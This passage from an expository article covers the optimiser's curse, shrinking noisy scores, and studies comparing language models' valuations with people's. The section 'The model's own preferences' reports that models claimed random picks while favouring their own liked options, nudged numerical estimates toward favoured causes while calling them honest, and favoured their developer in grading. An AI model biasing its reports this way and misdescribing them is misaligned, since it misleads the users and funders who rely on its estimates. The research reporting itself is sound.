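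Standardising would be a mistake for Ann and Ben, because it gives each of them +1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2, so the two assignments tie. It removes Ben's tripled scale, but it also removes the information that the choice of task matters twice as much to Ann. Benjamin and colleagues make the same criticism of standardising survey answers, which is why they rely on separate calibration questions.

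Keeping only each person's ranking discards the same information. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that numerical ratings can be more useful than the rankings they imply, even when each reviewer's scale is distorted in an arbitrary and unknown way.

Averaging over many people removes shifts that average zero, but not necessarily errors of scale. If scales average 1, the remaining bias is

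average report − average true value = covariance of scale and true value

Suppose two people's well-being is 80 and 60, and both stretch or compress their answers around a midpoint of 60. If the happier person has a scale of 0.5 and the other a scale of 1.5, they report 70 and 60. The average report is 65, but the true average is 70. The covariance between well-being and scale was negative in the survey too, so the raw averages were slightly too low for most questions. The correction had a much larger effect on inequality. The estimated variance of well-being fell by more than half after Benjamin and colleagues removed random error and differences in scale use.

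Their method puts everybody on the average respondent's scale, which need not be the scale of true welfare. If all respondents exaggerate in the same way, calibration questions cannot reveal it. Kaiser also asks whether the results hold across cultures, since the respondents were American online workers. A language model that makes valuations for other people may also fit some of them much better than others, as *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) found for customers' choices.

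### The optimiser's curse

Noise might seem harmless to an estimated total because it averages zero. But that holds only for options chosen without looking at the scores.

When the fund chooses among ten projects with ρ = 0.5 and independent errors, its scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, twice that of the true values, so the highest score averages about 162. But the winning project is worth only about 115 on average, as calculated earlier, so the fund should expect the project's value to fall about 46 points short of its score.

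Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and stressed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. Projects with a true value of 115 score 115 on average, but most projects that score 162 have true values closer to the average and errors that raised their scores.

The overstatement is largest when the options are nearly equal, but it can still be noticeable when the best option is nearly always chosen. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. If the true values are instead spaced 2 units apart, the best option is chosen 92 per cent of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still on average 0.21 too high. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

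The 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse* emphasises that the curse is an inflated estimate, not a bad choice among the options. But an inflated estimate can still lead the fund to spend money that would do more good elsewhere.

Over many decisions, the overestimates add up rather than cancel out. Suppose the fund chooses the higher-scoring of two projects in each of 100 countries. If the chosen projects' scores are about 17 points too high on average, the estimated total is about 1,700 points too high.

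### Shrinking the scores

The correction follows from the earlier result that projects with a standardised score z have an average true value of 100 + 20ρz. For a score S, z is (S − 100)/40. When the error is independent of V, ρ is the standard deviation of V divided by that of S, or 20/40. Substituting both gives

average V at a given S = 100 + 0.25 × (S − 100)

The general form is

shrunk score = mean + [variance of V / (variance of V + variance of error)] × (S − mean)

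The fraction in brackets is ρ². A winner with a score of 161.6 has a shrunk score of 100 + 0.25 × 61.6 = 115.4, which is what such a winner is worth on average.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of competing projects, because their scores add no information about this one. Smith and Winkler call this kind of Bayesian adjustment "disciplined skepticism". Shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged if they are all equally noisy, but it can change which project ranks first if some are noisier than others, as in the earlier example of two reviewers.

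Shrinkage doesn't recover the value the fund loses by choosing badly. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections for randomised experiments and concludes that the right one depends on the decision-maker's aim and the likely size of the effects.

To apply the formula, the fund has to know the mean true value in the population and how much of the variance in scores is error. It can estimate the error share through repeated scoring. If two reviewers make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between their scores equals the shrinkage factor, 0.25 here. But if the reviewers share a prejudice, their scores will correlate more strongly, and the fund will shrink too little. If the scores also have an unknown shift or scale, the fund can't detect it from agreement between reviewers and will need some true values.

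The score also has to be shrunk towards the mean of the right population. If the winning project comes from a group of pre-screened applicants with a mean true value of 140 and the usual spread, a score of 162 implies a true value of about 145. Shrinking the score towards 100 would underestimate that value by 30 points.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that such adjustments are sensitive to assumptions about the population. They work at Meta, which uses the same experiments to select changes and to estimate their effects. To reduce this sensitivity, they let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. In simulations in the 2026 version of the paper, ordinary shrinkage performed best when its assumptions were exactly right. As true effects grew larger than assumed, it increasingly overcorrected, and the unadjusted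 estimates improved.

Shrinking every score by the same proportion is also wrong when the relation between score and true value isn't a straight line. If the errors are normal with a known variance, the fund can use a more general correction, Tweedie's formula, which *SAGE* (2026) applies to the selection of prompts for language models:

average V at a given S = S + (variance of error) × (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores at S)

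For the winner in the example, the slope is −0.0385 and the variance of the error is 1,200, so the correction is again −46 points. This formula works for any distribution of true values, but it doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme scores may need to shrink almost all the way to the mean.

### Choosing and evaluating with the same scores

If the fund measures its gain with the scores it used to choose, it will report 61.6 points instead of 15.4. This overstates the gain by a factor of 1/ρ², which is 4 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.2 at ρ = 0.9.

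Allocations among people have the same problem. Suppose Ann and Ben must each take one of two tasks and are equally good at both, so the assignment makes no difference. If each person is scored on each task, and each of the four scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher-scoring assignment will still appear to beat a random one by 8 points on average.

A fresh score can solve this. If a new reviewer with independent, unbiased errors scores only the winning project, that score will average 115. This holds even if the new score is as noisy as the first, because the new reviewer's errors did not affect which project the fund picked. A single new score is still a poor guide to a project's value, but the average of such scores over many winners will be close to their true average.

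Asking Ben to score the tasks again wouldn't help, because his new scores would also be three times too large and the estimate would still be 28. An independent measure has to be free of the original measure's shift and scale errors, as well as its noise.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that researchers often overlook this. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to design a policy and then reported how much it would improve results. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model to design the policy and to evaluate it.

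Training a second model on separate data removes the shared noise but can leave a shared bias. In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose and then drops to zero just before the maximum. If the peak is 100 points at 99 per cent of the maximum dose, a straight line through the origin fits well, with a correlation of 0.98. But the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 points at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data would give the same prediction.

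Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real proposal to send refugees in the United States to the places where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. In the simulation, some refugees were more employable than others and some places had more jobs, but no refugee suited one place better than another. Because every place was filled to capacity, these differences cancelled like Ann's and Ben's shifts, and no assignment could raise expected employment. The usual evaluation method still produced an estimated gain of around 60 per cent.

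Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who made the original proposal, replied with an independent check in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Resettlement officers had assigned many refugees more or less at random, so some had gone by chance to the place the algorithm would have chosen. The researchers used these refugees' actual outcomes, giving more weight to those in places that received few people. They also tried two methods that start from the model's predictions and correct them with actual outcomes. The table gives the estimated rise in employment, in percentage points, from a starting rate of about 34 per cent.

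| Evaluation | Original data | 95% interval | 2016 data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions | 13.2 | – | 8.4 | – |
| Actual outcomes only | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Corrected predictions | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 to 17.0 |
| Corrected predictions, location-specific weights | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 | 8.6 | 2.4 to 14.8 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original gains did not come from the winner's curse, another name for the same kind of selection bias. They suggest that their models pulled predictions towards the mean, much as shrinkage does, and so understated the differences between places. Bastani and colleagues show that pulling predictions towards the mean can also create false gains. If nearly all past refugees went to one city, the data can't show whether education helps people find work everywhere or only in that city. A model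 that shrinks its estimates splits the effect of education between the two explanations, and so predicts a benefit from matching people to places even if none exists.

The independent estimates make a real gain more likely than not, but leave its size very uncertain. On the original data, the intervals run from below zero to about twice the model's figure. Because they are also compatible with that figure being substantially inflated, the close agreement between some of the point estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that the original method of evaluation could have reported a large gain whether or not there was one, but they say it doesn't prove the real policy ineffective.

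## How closely language models' valuations match people's

An LLM valuation agent is a large language model that assigns values to goods or outcomes on a person's behalf. The fund could use one to estimate how much each beneficiary would gain from each project, because asking the beneficiaries themselves would take far too many questions. The agent may rank options in the wrong order, or it may rank them correctly but value them on the wrong scale. Several research teams have looked for both errors by comparing models' valuations with people's.

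### From a model's answers to a value

The simplest way to get a valuation is to ask the model for one, such as a price in dollars or a rating from 0 to 100.

An analyst can instead have the model make many choices between pairs of options and work out which values would explain them. Suppose a harbour view raises the chance that the model chooses a hotel room by 10 percentage points, and every extra $100 on the price lowers it by 2 points. The model's implied willingness to pay for the view is then $500, the price increase that would cancel out the view's effect. If the model answers at random a fifth of the time, both effects shrink by a fifth, so the estimate stays the same. But every valuation depends on how strongly the model reacts to price. If it reacts half as strongly to price as people do, and exactly as they do to everything else, all its valuations come out twice as high as theirs.

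A third method uses lotteries, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory of utility. The model estimates the probability p at which a person would be indifferent between getting an item for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble gives the person their favourite item with probability p and their least favourite otherwise. The item's utility is p. Each person's favourite scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0, so adding these utilities across people has the same drawback as adding standardised scores.

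### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked people and a language model which of two lives they would prefer. The researchers started from 28 short life stories, each describing a person's family, work, hobbies and death. They randomly varied the household income, age at death and year of birth, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health.

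In March and April 2025, they asked a sample of Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, to choose between pairs of these stories. Their analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They gave the same pairs to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it that it was an adult American. In one run the model had to answer immediately, and in another it reasoned first. Nobody had published the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training.

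Two people's choices on the same pair of stories correlated at 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a random person's at 0.33 when it answered directly and at 0.36 when it reasoned. Each story in a pair was about equally likely to be chosen, so each correlation equals the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Two people therefore agreed 61 per cent of the time, while the model agreed with a person 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 68 per cent when it reasoned.

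The model predicts a stranger's choice better than another stranger's choice does, but this is a weak comparison because people answer inconsistently and have different tastes. When respondents saw a pair again four weeks later, their new choices correlated with their old ones at only 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model's direct answers and 6 per cent for its reasoned ones. With this noise removed, people still split 80 to 20, on average, over which life in a pair they prefer.

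These estimates imply that even a perfect, noise-free predictor of the majority's preference would correlate at only about 0.41 with a random person's answer, so 0.33 and 0.36 are fairly close to the maximum. According to Abdel Haq and colleagues, the model correctly inferred the majority's preference for 86 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 per cent when it reasoned. The margins of error include 100 per cent.

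A fund that wants to know what most beneficiaries would prefer can therefore rely on the model more than a correlation of 0.33 suggests. An agent that acts for one person has less reason to rely on it, because that person may be in the minority. Telling the model about each respondent changed many of its choices but barely improved their agreement with the respondent's own. In one run it received the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another it also received their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk, work and long life. With all this information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones.

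### Better predictions, worse valuations

The same choices also show how much income each feature of a life is worth. Across the 28 stories, ignoring the details that varied at random, the model's direct valuations correlated with people's at 0.92. They were also on the same scale, so when people valued a story at an extra 10 per cent of income, the model's valuation was about the same. When the model reasoned before answering, the correlation fell to 0.76 and the differences between stories were about 28 per cent too large, though that excess is within the margin of error.

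The models' valuations of single features were less accurate. Only two features, a longer life and hardship at work, could be valued precisely from people's responses, because responses about the others were not consistent enough. The table shows how far each model's valuations were above or below people's, with older and smaller OpenAI models for comparison.

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Error in value of longer life | Error in value of hardship at work |
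|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at valuing longevity and income. Much of the difference comes from its response to income. With reasoning, the model responded about twice as strongly to longevity as people did but 11 per cent less strongly to income, so it valued a longer life at nearly 2.3 times as much income as people did. Without reasoning, it responded 84 per cent too strongly to longevity and 27 per cent too strongly to income, so the errors partly cancelled.

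A model can overvalue longevity and still predict most choices, because this changes its prediction only when the two lives are close in value. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning focuses the model on the most prominent features of a story. That would help it predict which story people prefer, but not estimate how much income makes up for a lost year of life.

The difference would matter if the fund compared a clinic with a cash programme. Suppose the cash is worth 100 points, and people would value the extra years of life from the clinic at 60. Using GPT-5.4's reasoned valuations, the fund would score the clinic at about 136 points and choose it, even though people prefer the cash.

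The direct valuations are better, but the study doesn't show that they are accurate. Their errors are not statistically different from zero, but the 95 per cent intervals run from −2 to 91 per cent for longevity and from −66 to 3 per cent for hardship. GPT-4o had the smallest errors in the table, but its choices agreed with people's less often than most other models' did, so selecting the model whose choices correlated best with people's would have meant rejecting it.

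### What a hotel room is worth

Models' valuations of more ordinary goods were further from people's. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models book hotel rooms for a user. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price and six other features. The researchers compared the willingness to pay implied by these choices with people's, as estimated in a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel. The figures are in Hong Kong dollars per night, for rooms costing 1,600 to 3,200.

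| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 241 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 8 | 11 | 18 |
| Access to hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 68 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 12 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 378 |

People value the view most, but all three models give club access the highest value. If we count the move from the 10th to the 26th floor as a single feature, the correlation between each model's six valuations and people's is about −0.28 for Llama, −0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for Gemini. Six features are too few for precise correlations, but even the highest is far below the 0.92 for life stories.

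Reusens and colleagues conclude that models tend to overestimate willingness to pay. Llama and GPT-4o do, but Gemini doesn't when it knows nothing about the user. People would pay $2,072 more for a room with every extra on the 26th floor than for a basic room on the 10th. The figure is $5,746 for Llama, $3,027 for GPT-4o and $1,701 for Gemini. Even a shopping agent that gets this total roughly right could choose the wrong room.

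The comparison is imperfect because the human figures come from one hotel more than a decade ago, and a guest smartphone is probably worth less now than it was then. Adjusting for inflation raises the human figures by 18 per cent, which is too little to explain most of the gaps.

Reusens and colleagues also tested four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These often chose the first room whatever its features, and some of their choices implied a preference for higher prices. Such a preference makes the calculation meaningless, because no added benefit is needed to offset a higher price. The researchers left these models out of their main results.

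### Past choices and personas

A real booking agent would know something about its user. When Reusens and colleagues showed the models three earlier bookings in which the user took the cheaper room, the valuations moved closer to the human average. Most of the valuations had started too high, so evidence of thrift could have brought them closer even if the models hadn't learned to value rooms as people do. Three expensive bookings raised the valuations instead, multiplying the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10.4 for Gemini.

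Descriptions of the user had even larger effects. When the user was described as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95 per cent of the time. Real leisure travellers in the 2015 study would have paid 726 dollars for a harbour view. When the user was described as being on a business trip with all expenses paid by the company, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to 14,162 dollars, compared with 513 for real business travellers. When three expensive bookings were added to the business description, Gemini favoured higher prices.

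The business figures look absurd partly because of the method. The prices of any two rooms differed by at most 1,600 dollars, so a value of 14,162 means only that the model almost ignored price. That was also a sensible response to a prompt saying that the company would pay and wanted the user to be comfortable. The student results are harder to justify, because even a traveller on a tight budget might pay a little more for a much better room. In both cases, the models treated a tendency as an almost absolute rule.

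If an agent allocating rooms among many people multiplies valuations by ten for everyone it assumes is a business traveller, those people will get most of the contested rooms, just as Ben got the wrong task when his scores were tripled.

### Order and wording

Language models' choices also depend on details unrelated to value, such as which option comes first. In the study of life stories, the order affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. When the model reasoned before answering, the effect was in the same direction as people's and 1.7 times as strong.

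Abdel Haq and colleagues examined this more closely in an earlier test with GPT-4o on 2,500 pairs. When the model gave its choice a probability of at least 80 per cent, swapping the two stories changed that probability by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 28 points when the probability was below 60 per cent. The labels also affected the answers, with X and Y distorting them more than A and B.

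In the hotel study, the same calculation used for the other features puts the value of being listed first at roughly 950 dollars for Llama 3.3 70B, more than the value of a harbour view. GPT-4o and Gemini showed no significant preference for either position.

The order of the options matters most when they are close in value, which limits the harm to any single decision. But if a website always lists its sponsors' rooms first, the errors all favour the same rooms and do not average out. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers removes the advantage of a fixed position, though it doubles the number of questions.

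Wording is harder to balance. The prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but described the other features in only a few words. When Reusens and colleagues deleted the explanation, Llama's valuation of club access fell from $1,874 to $864. Some of that fall is reasonable, since a club with breakfast is worth more than one with unknown benefits. But the researchers point out that sellers could exploit a model that gives too much weight to whatever they describe at length.

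### The model's own preferences

A model may also have preferences of its own that affect the values it reports for somebody else. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage* with 100 leisure activities. They first asked models to rate each activity from 0 to 100 by how much the model liked it. In separate conversations, they asked the models to settle a debate among friends by picking one of two activities completely at random.

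Random picks would have had no correlation with the ratings. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. When the model had a clock, whose digits it could have used as random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53. The model often checked the time before making up a rule for turning it into a choice. With a coin-flipping tool, which makes this harder, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

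The models' explanations seldom disclosed the bias and mostly presented the choice as random, so a user who read them would not find it. Betley and colleagues found the bias by changing a detail that should make no difference and comparing many answers.

They used the same approach for numerical estimates. In one test, a model had to estimate a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the user said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. In its reasoning, Claude often revised its estimate repeatedly until it reached the good side, while stating that the estimate was honest.

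When a fund asks a model how much good a project will do, the estimate may be too high if the model can infer which answer would send money to a cause it favours. Asking again won't remove the bias.

A model can also judge its own developer differently from other companies. Claude models gave a lower probability that the boom in AI investment would collapse when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such bias in this test, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. In a grading task, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 picked the best of four answers, which all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude favoured answers with an Anthropic label over those with a comparable OpenAI label, and GPT-5.4 did the reverse on one of the two sets of questions. Neither model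 was biased when instructed to load only the questions and answers, without the labels.

These tests do not measure how well the models would value things on behalf of a user who had expressed clear wishes, because the friends in the leisure test had expressed none. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the models' own ratings correlate strongly with their ratings of what would be good for the user, so some of the apparent bias could be an attempt to help, although the models still did not choose randomly when the user had asked them to.

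A shared bias of this kind does harm when many people rely on the same model. If the model overrates hiking and thousands of groups use it to choose a weekend activity, too many will go hiking, whereas a thousand human advisers would have different biases.

### Allocating tasks by written descriptions

The strongest reason to use an LLM valuation agent is that people won't supply detailed valuations themselves. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 online workers to rank 50 small paid tasks that began in random order. Fully sorting 50 randomly ordered items takes at least 39 moves on average, but the submitted rankings were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest where it was.

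Before the ranking, each worker wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked. One wrote that they wanted short tasks without a webcam. A language model, which the paper does not name, used the lottery method to turn each description into utilities for all 50 tasks. The worker's own top-ranked task served as the favourite, and the model chose the least favourite from the description.

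The order of these utilities agreed with people's rankings much better than chance. Disagreement tended to be lower for workers who had made more moves (a correlation of −0.38). Rusak and colleagues infer that the model's real accuracy is higher than the comparison with careless rankings suggests. This is plausible, but people who rank carefully may also write better descriptions, in which case the model would be less accurate for everyone else.

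The researchers then used the two kinds of data to assign tasks in simulated markets of 50 people, with one task for each person. They compared three mechanisms:

- In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order, and each gets the best remaining task on their own ranking.
- In the job application game, each person applies for one task. If several people apply for the same task, one of them gets it by lot and the others get nothing.
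- In the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, everyone has the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task. Popular tasks have higher prices. This mechanism used the language model's utilities, because it needs to know how strongly a person prefers one task to another.

The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism suits utilities from lotteries, which have no common scale across people, because it doesn't need one. Each person's utilities affect only how that person spends a fixed budget, so exaggerating them all by the same factor changes nothing.

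In congested markets, where people wanted similar tasks, this mechanism produced much more total utility than the other two. But the calculation used the language model's utilities both to assign the tasks and to judge the result, which can produce apparent gains that aren't real. Rusak and colleagues recognised this problem and replied that the utilities agree closely with people's top choices, though for the first choice this is true by design. They also judged the results by people's own rankings, and again found that the mechanism coped better with congestion.

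The most independent check was a follow-up two days later. Of the 781 workers, 704 came back and chose among the tasks that the three mechanisms had assigned to them, without knowing which mechanism had assigned each task. Comparing three tasks takes little effort, so these choices should be more reliable than the long rankings. In uncongested markets, about 45 per cent chose the task from the job application game, about 35 per cent chose the task from random serial dictatorship, and the Hylland–Zeckhauser task came last. In congested markets, the Hylland–Zeckhauser share rose substantially and the job application share fell to about 30 per cent, but random serial dictatorship had the largest share.

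The paper says that participants prefer the language model's matches to simpler alternatives under high congestion, but its results support only the weaker conclusion that those matches became more competitive under congestion. The simplest use of people's own incomplete rankings still did best. The follow-up also makes the job application game look better than it should. When the game left somebody without a task, that person chose between the other two options, so the comparison doesn't count the harm of getting nothing.

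The follow-up was not an ideal test of the language model either. People's options usually included a task near the top of their list, where their own rankings are most accurate. A model's utilities should help most in choices among middling tasks, which people made little effort to sort.

### Small errors in auctions

An agent that bids for a person needs more accurate valuations, because its mistakes affect which items it wins. In *LaMP-Val*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 bidders competing for 500 items. The winner of each item paid the second-highest bid, and true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the valuations reduced the bidders' gain by 9.6 per cent, and raising the standard deviation to 0.1 turned the gain into a loss.

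Valuations with errors of 0.1 still have a correlation of about 0.94 with the true values. This isn't enough for competitive bidding, because with 20 bidders the highest true value exceeds the second highest by only about 0.05 on average. A bidder whose errors are twice that size will often win an item by overrating it, and then pay a price raised by someone else's overestimate. A score with the same correlation would be excellent for choosing among the fund's projects, because their cost doesn't depend on how highly others rate them.

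Sun and colleagues then tested language models on data from a shopping website. They gave each model a product description and a customer's review, and had it predict whether that customer would want the item and estimate what it was worth to them. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly gave values too low, and often zero. GPT-4's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 6. After further training on examples from the same data, the Mistral model's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.6.

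This improvement clearly shows that the trained model learned to predict prices, but it is much less certain that the model learned what a product is worth to a particular customer. The "true" values in the data were the prices people had paid, on the assumption that prices come close to buyers' valuations in a large market. But most buyers value a product at more than its price, or they would have no reason to buy it. Even when a customer disliked the item, the "true" value was its price, so a model that gave zero for an unwanted product was scored as badly wrong.

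### Guessing first and asking later

An agent can ask a person about some of their valuations and guess others. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) introduces agents that do this in auctions where people bid on bundles of goods, such as a tablet with a matching pencil. Six goods can form 64 bundles, counting the empty one, which is too many for most people to value one by one.

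In these auctions, each bidder has an agent that bids for them. The auctioneer works out the best allocation for the current bids, sets prices, and asks whether each bidder is satisfied. If a bidder is not, their agent asks them more questions and revises their bids. A conventional agent learns the exact value of one bundle at a time. The new agents also used the July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to guess the values of bundles they had not yet asked about.

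The conventional agent needed about ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75 per cent of the highest possible total value. An agent that guessed the missing values needed four, and one that also began with an open question about the bidder's preferences needed two. Unlike recovery, these percentages include the value a random allocation would have achieved, so all the agents look somewhat better.

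Huang and colleagues had the agents multiply every guessed value by 0.75 before bidding, because a guess that is too high can push up prices and make the bidder pay more than a bundle is worth. The discount also distorts comparisons between bundles, because it doesn't apply to values the bidder has confirmed. If the agent correctly guesses that one bundle is worth $40, it bids only $30 for it, which is less than it bids for a bundle with a confirmed value of $35.

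The hybrid agent removes this distortion over time. It relies on guesses for the first ten rounds, then switches to the conventional questions and multiplies the remaining guesses by 0.95 each round. After 50 more rounds, a guess has shrunk to about 8 per cent of its earlier value. By then, exact answers have replaced the guesses that matter, and the auction reaches the best allocation.

The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no people. GPT-4o mini also played the 27 bidders, so the agents were estimating values the same model had made up. The researchers checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash derived similar values from the same bidder descriptions, which suggests that the results don't depend on one company's model. But two models can agree and both be wrong about how much people value something, as all three models were about a hotel club.

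The hybrid's eventual accuracy is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from the bidder's own answers. The hybrid took about ten more interactions than the conventional agent to learn a bidder's values exactly, since the language model sometimes asked unhelpful questions. After 50 interactions, however, the hybrid's estimates were closer than the conventional agent's. A bidder who stops early would therefore do better with the hybrid, provided the language model guesses a real person's values about as well as it guessed the simulated bidders' values.

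## Checking and correcting a proxy with a small sample of true values

The auction agents multiplied every guess by 0.75 without knowing how wrong their guesses were. A small sample of true values, which machine-learning researchers call labels, shows how wrong the guesses are. The fund can use labels to correct an estimated total and to check whether its score is good enough to choose by.

### Subtracting the average error

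Suppose a language model scores all of the fund's 10,000 projects, and the average score is 114. The fund then picks 100 projects at random and pays for studies that establish their true values. In this sample, the scores average 117 and the true values average 102, so the scores are 15 points too high on average. Subtracting 15 from 114 gives a corrected average of 99 for all the projects.

If the model had scored every project 30 points higher, the overall average would be 144, the average error would be 45, and the corrected average would still be 99. A constant bias raises the overall average and the average error equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Errors that vary between projects may not cancel exactly, but because the fund chose the sample at random, the sample's average error is correct on average, and so is the corrected estimate.

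Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. With n labels and N other scored projects, its 95 per cent confidence interval is

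corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of errors / n + variance of scores / N)

When N is large, the width depends almost entirely on how much the errors vary, whatever their average. If a fund's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value and their errors are independent of true value, the fund would do better to ignore the scores and average the labels. The errors have a standard deviation of 34.6 points, compared with 20 for the true values. With 100 labels, the corrected average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average of the labels. At ρ = 0.9, the correction reduces the standard error to about 1.0.

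### How many labels a correlation is worth

The estimate of 99 can also be written as 102 + (114 − 117). The sampled projects scored 3 points above the overall average, so the correction assumes that their true values are 3 points above average too. That is too much when scores are noisy. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic therefore multiply the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = average V in the sample + λ × (average S overall − average S in the sample)

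A weight of 0 uses only the labels, and a weight of 1 makes the full correction. With unlimited proxy scores, the overall average of S is known exactly, and the variance of the estimate is

(variance of V − 2λ × covariance of S and V + λ² × variance of S) / n

This is smallest when λ equals the covariance divided by the variance of S. For the fund that is 0.25, the same factor by which it should shrink a winner's score, and the estimate becomes 101.25. Substituting the best λ into the formula leaves

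variance of V × (1 − ρ²) / n

The plain average of the labels has a variance of (variance of V)/n. So n labels combined with the proxy are as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone:

| Correlation ρ | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 |

A mediocre proxy is therefore much more useful for choosing than for saving labels. If proxy and true values are jointly normal, a proxy with ρ = 0.5 delivers half the possible gain from choosing the best project, but reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by only a quarter. The saving is smaller if few unlabelled projects have proxy scores. With 100 labelled projects and proxy scores for only 100 others, the estimate is as precise as one from 114 labels without the proxy.

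In simulation, the same idea is called the method of control variates. An analyst reduces the noise in one average by using a related quantity whose average is known. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used the method to evaluate computer-written summaries and answers. It saved only 7 to 13 per cent of the cost, because the automatic scores of the time correlated weakly with human judgements and the judgements themselves were noisy.

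In practice the fund must also estimate λ from its labels, and with few labels this can make the result less accurate than using the labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted method is guaranteed to improve on the labels alone only for large samples, although Angelopoulos and colleagues, who proposed it, say it always does. For normally distributed data and unlimited proxy scores, the method helps only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.25 with 18 labels and 0.1 with 102.

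Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the average also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues avoid this by choosing λ on one half of the labels and estimating the average on the other, then swapping the halves. With 18 labels, this raises the break-even correlation to 0.38. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels. In about 3.7 million simulated tests, its false positive rate stayed close to the intended level.

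### An accurate judge and a wrong ranking

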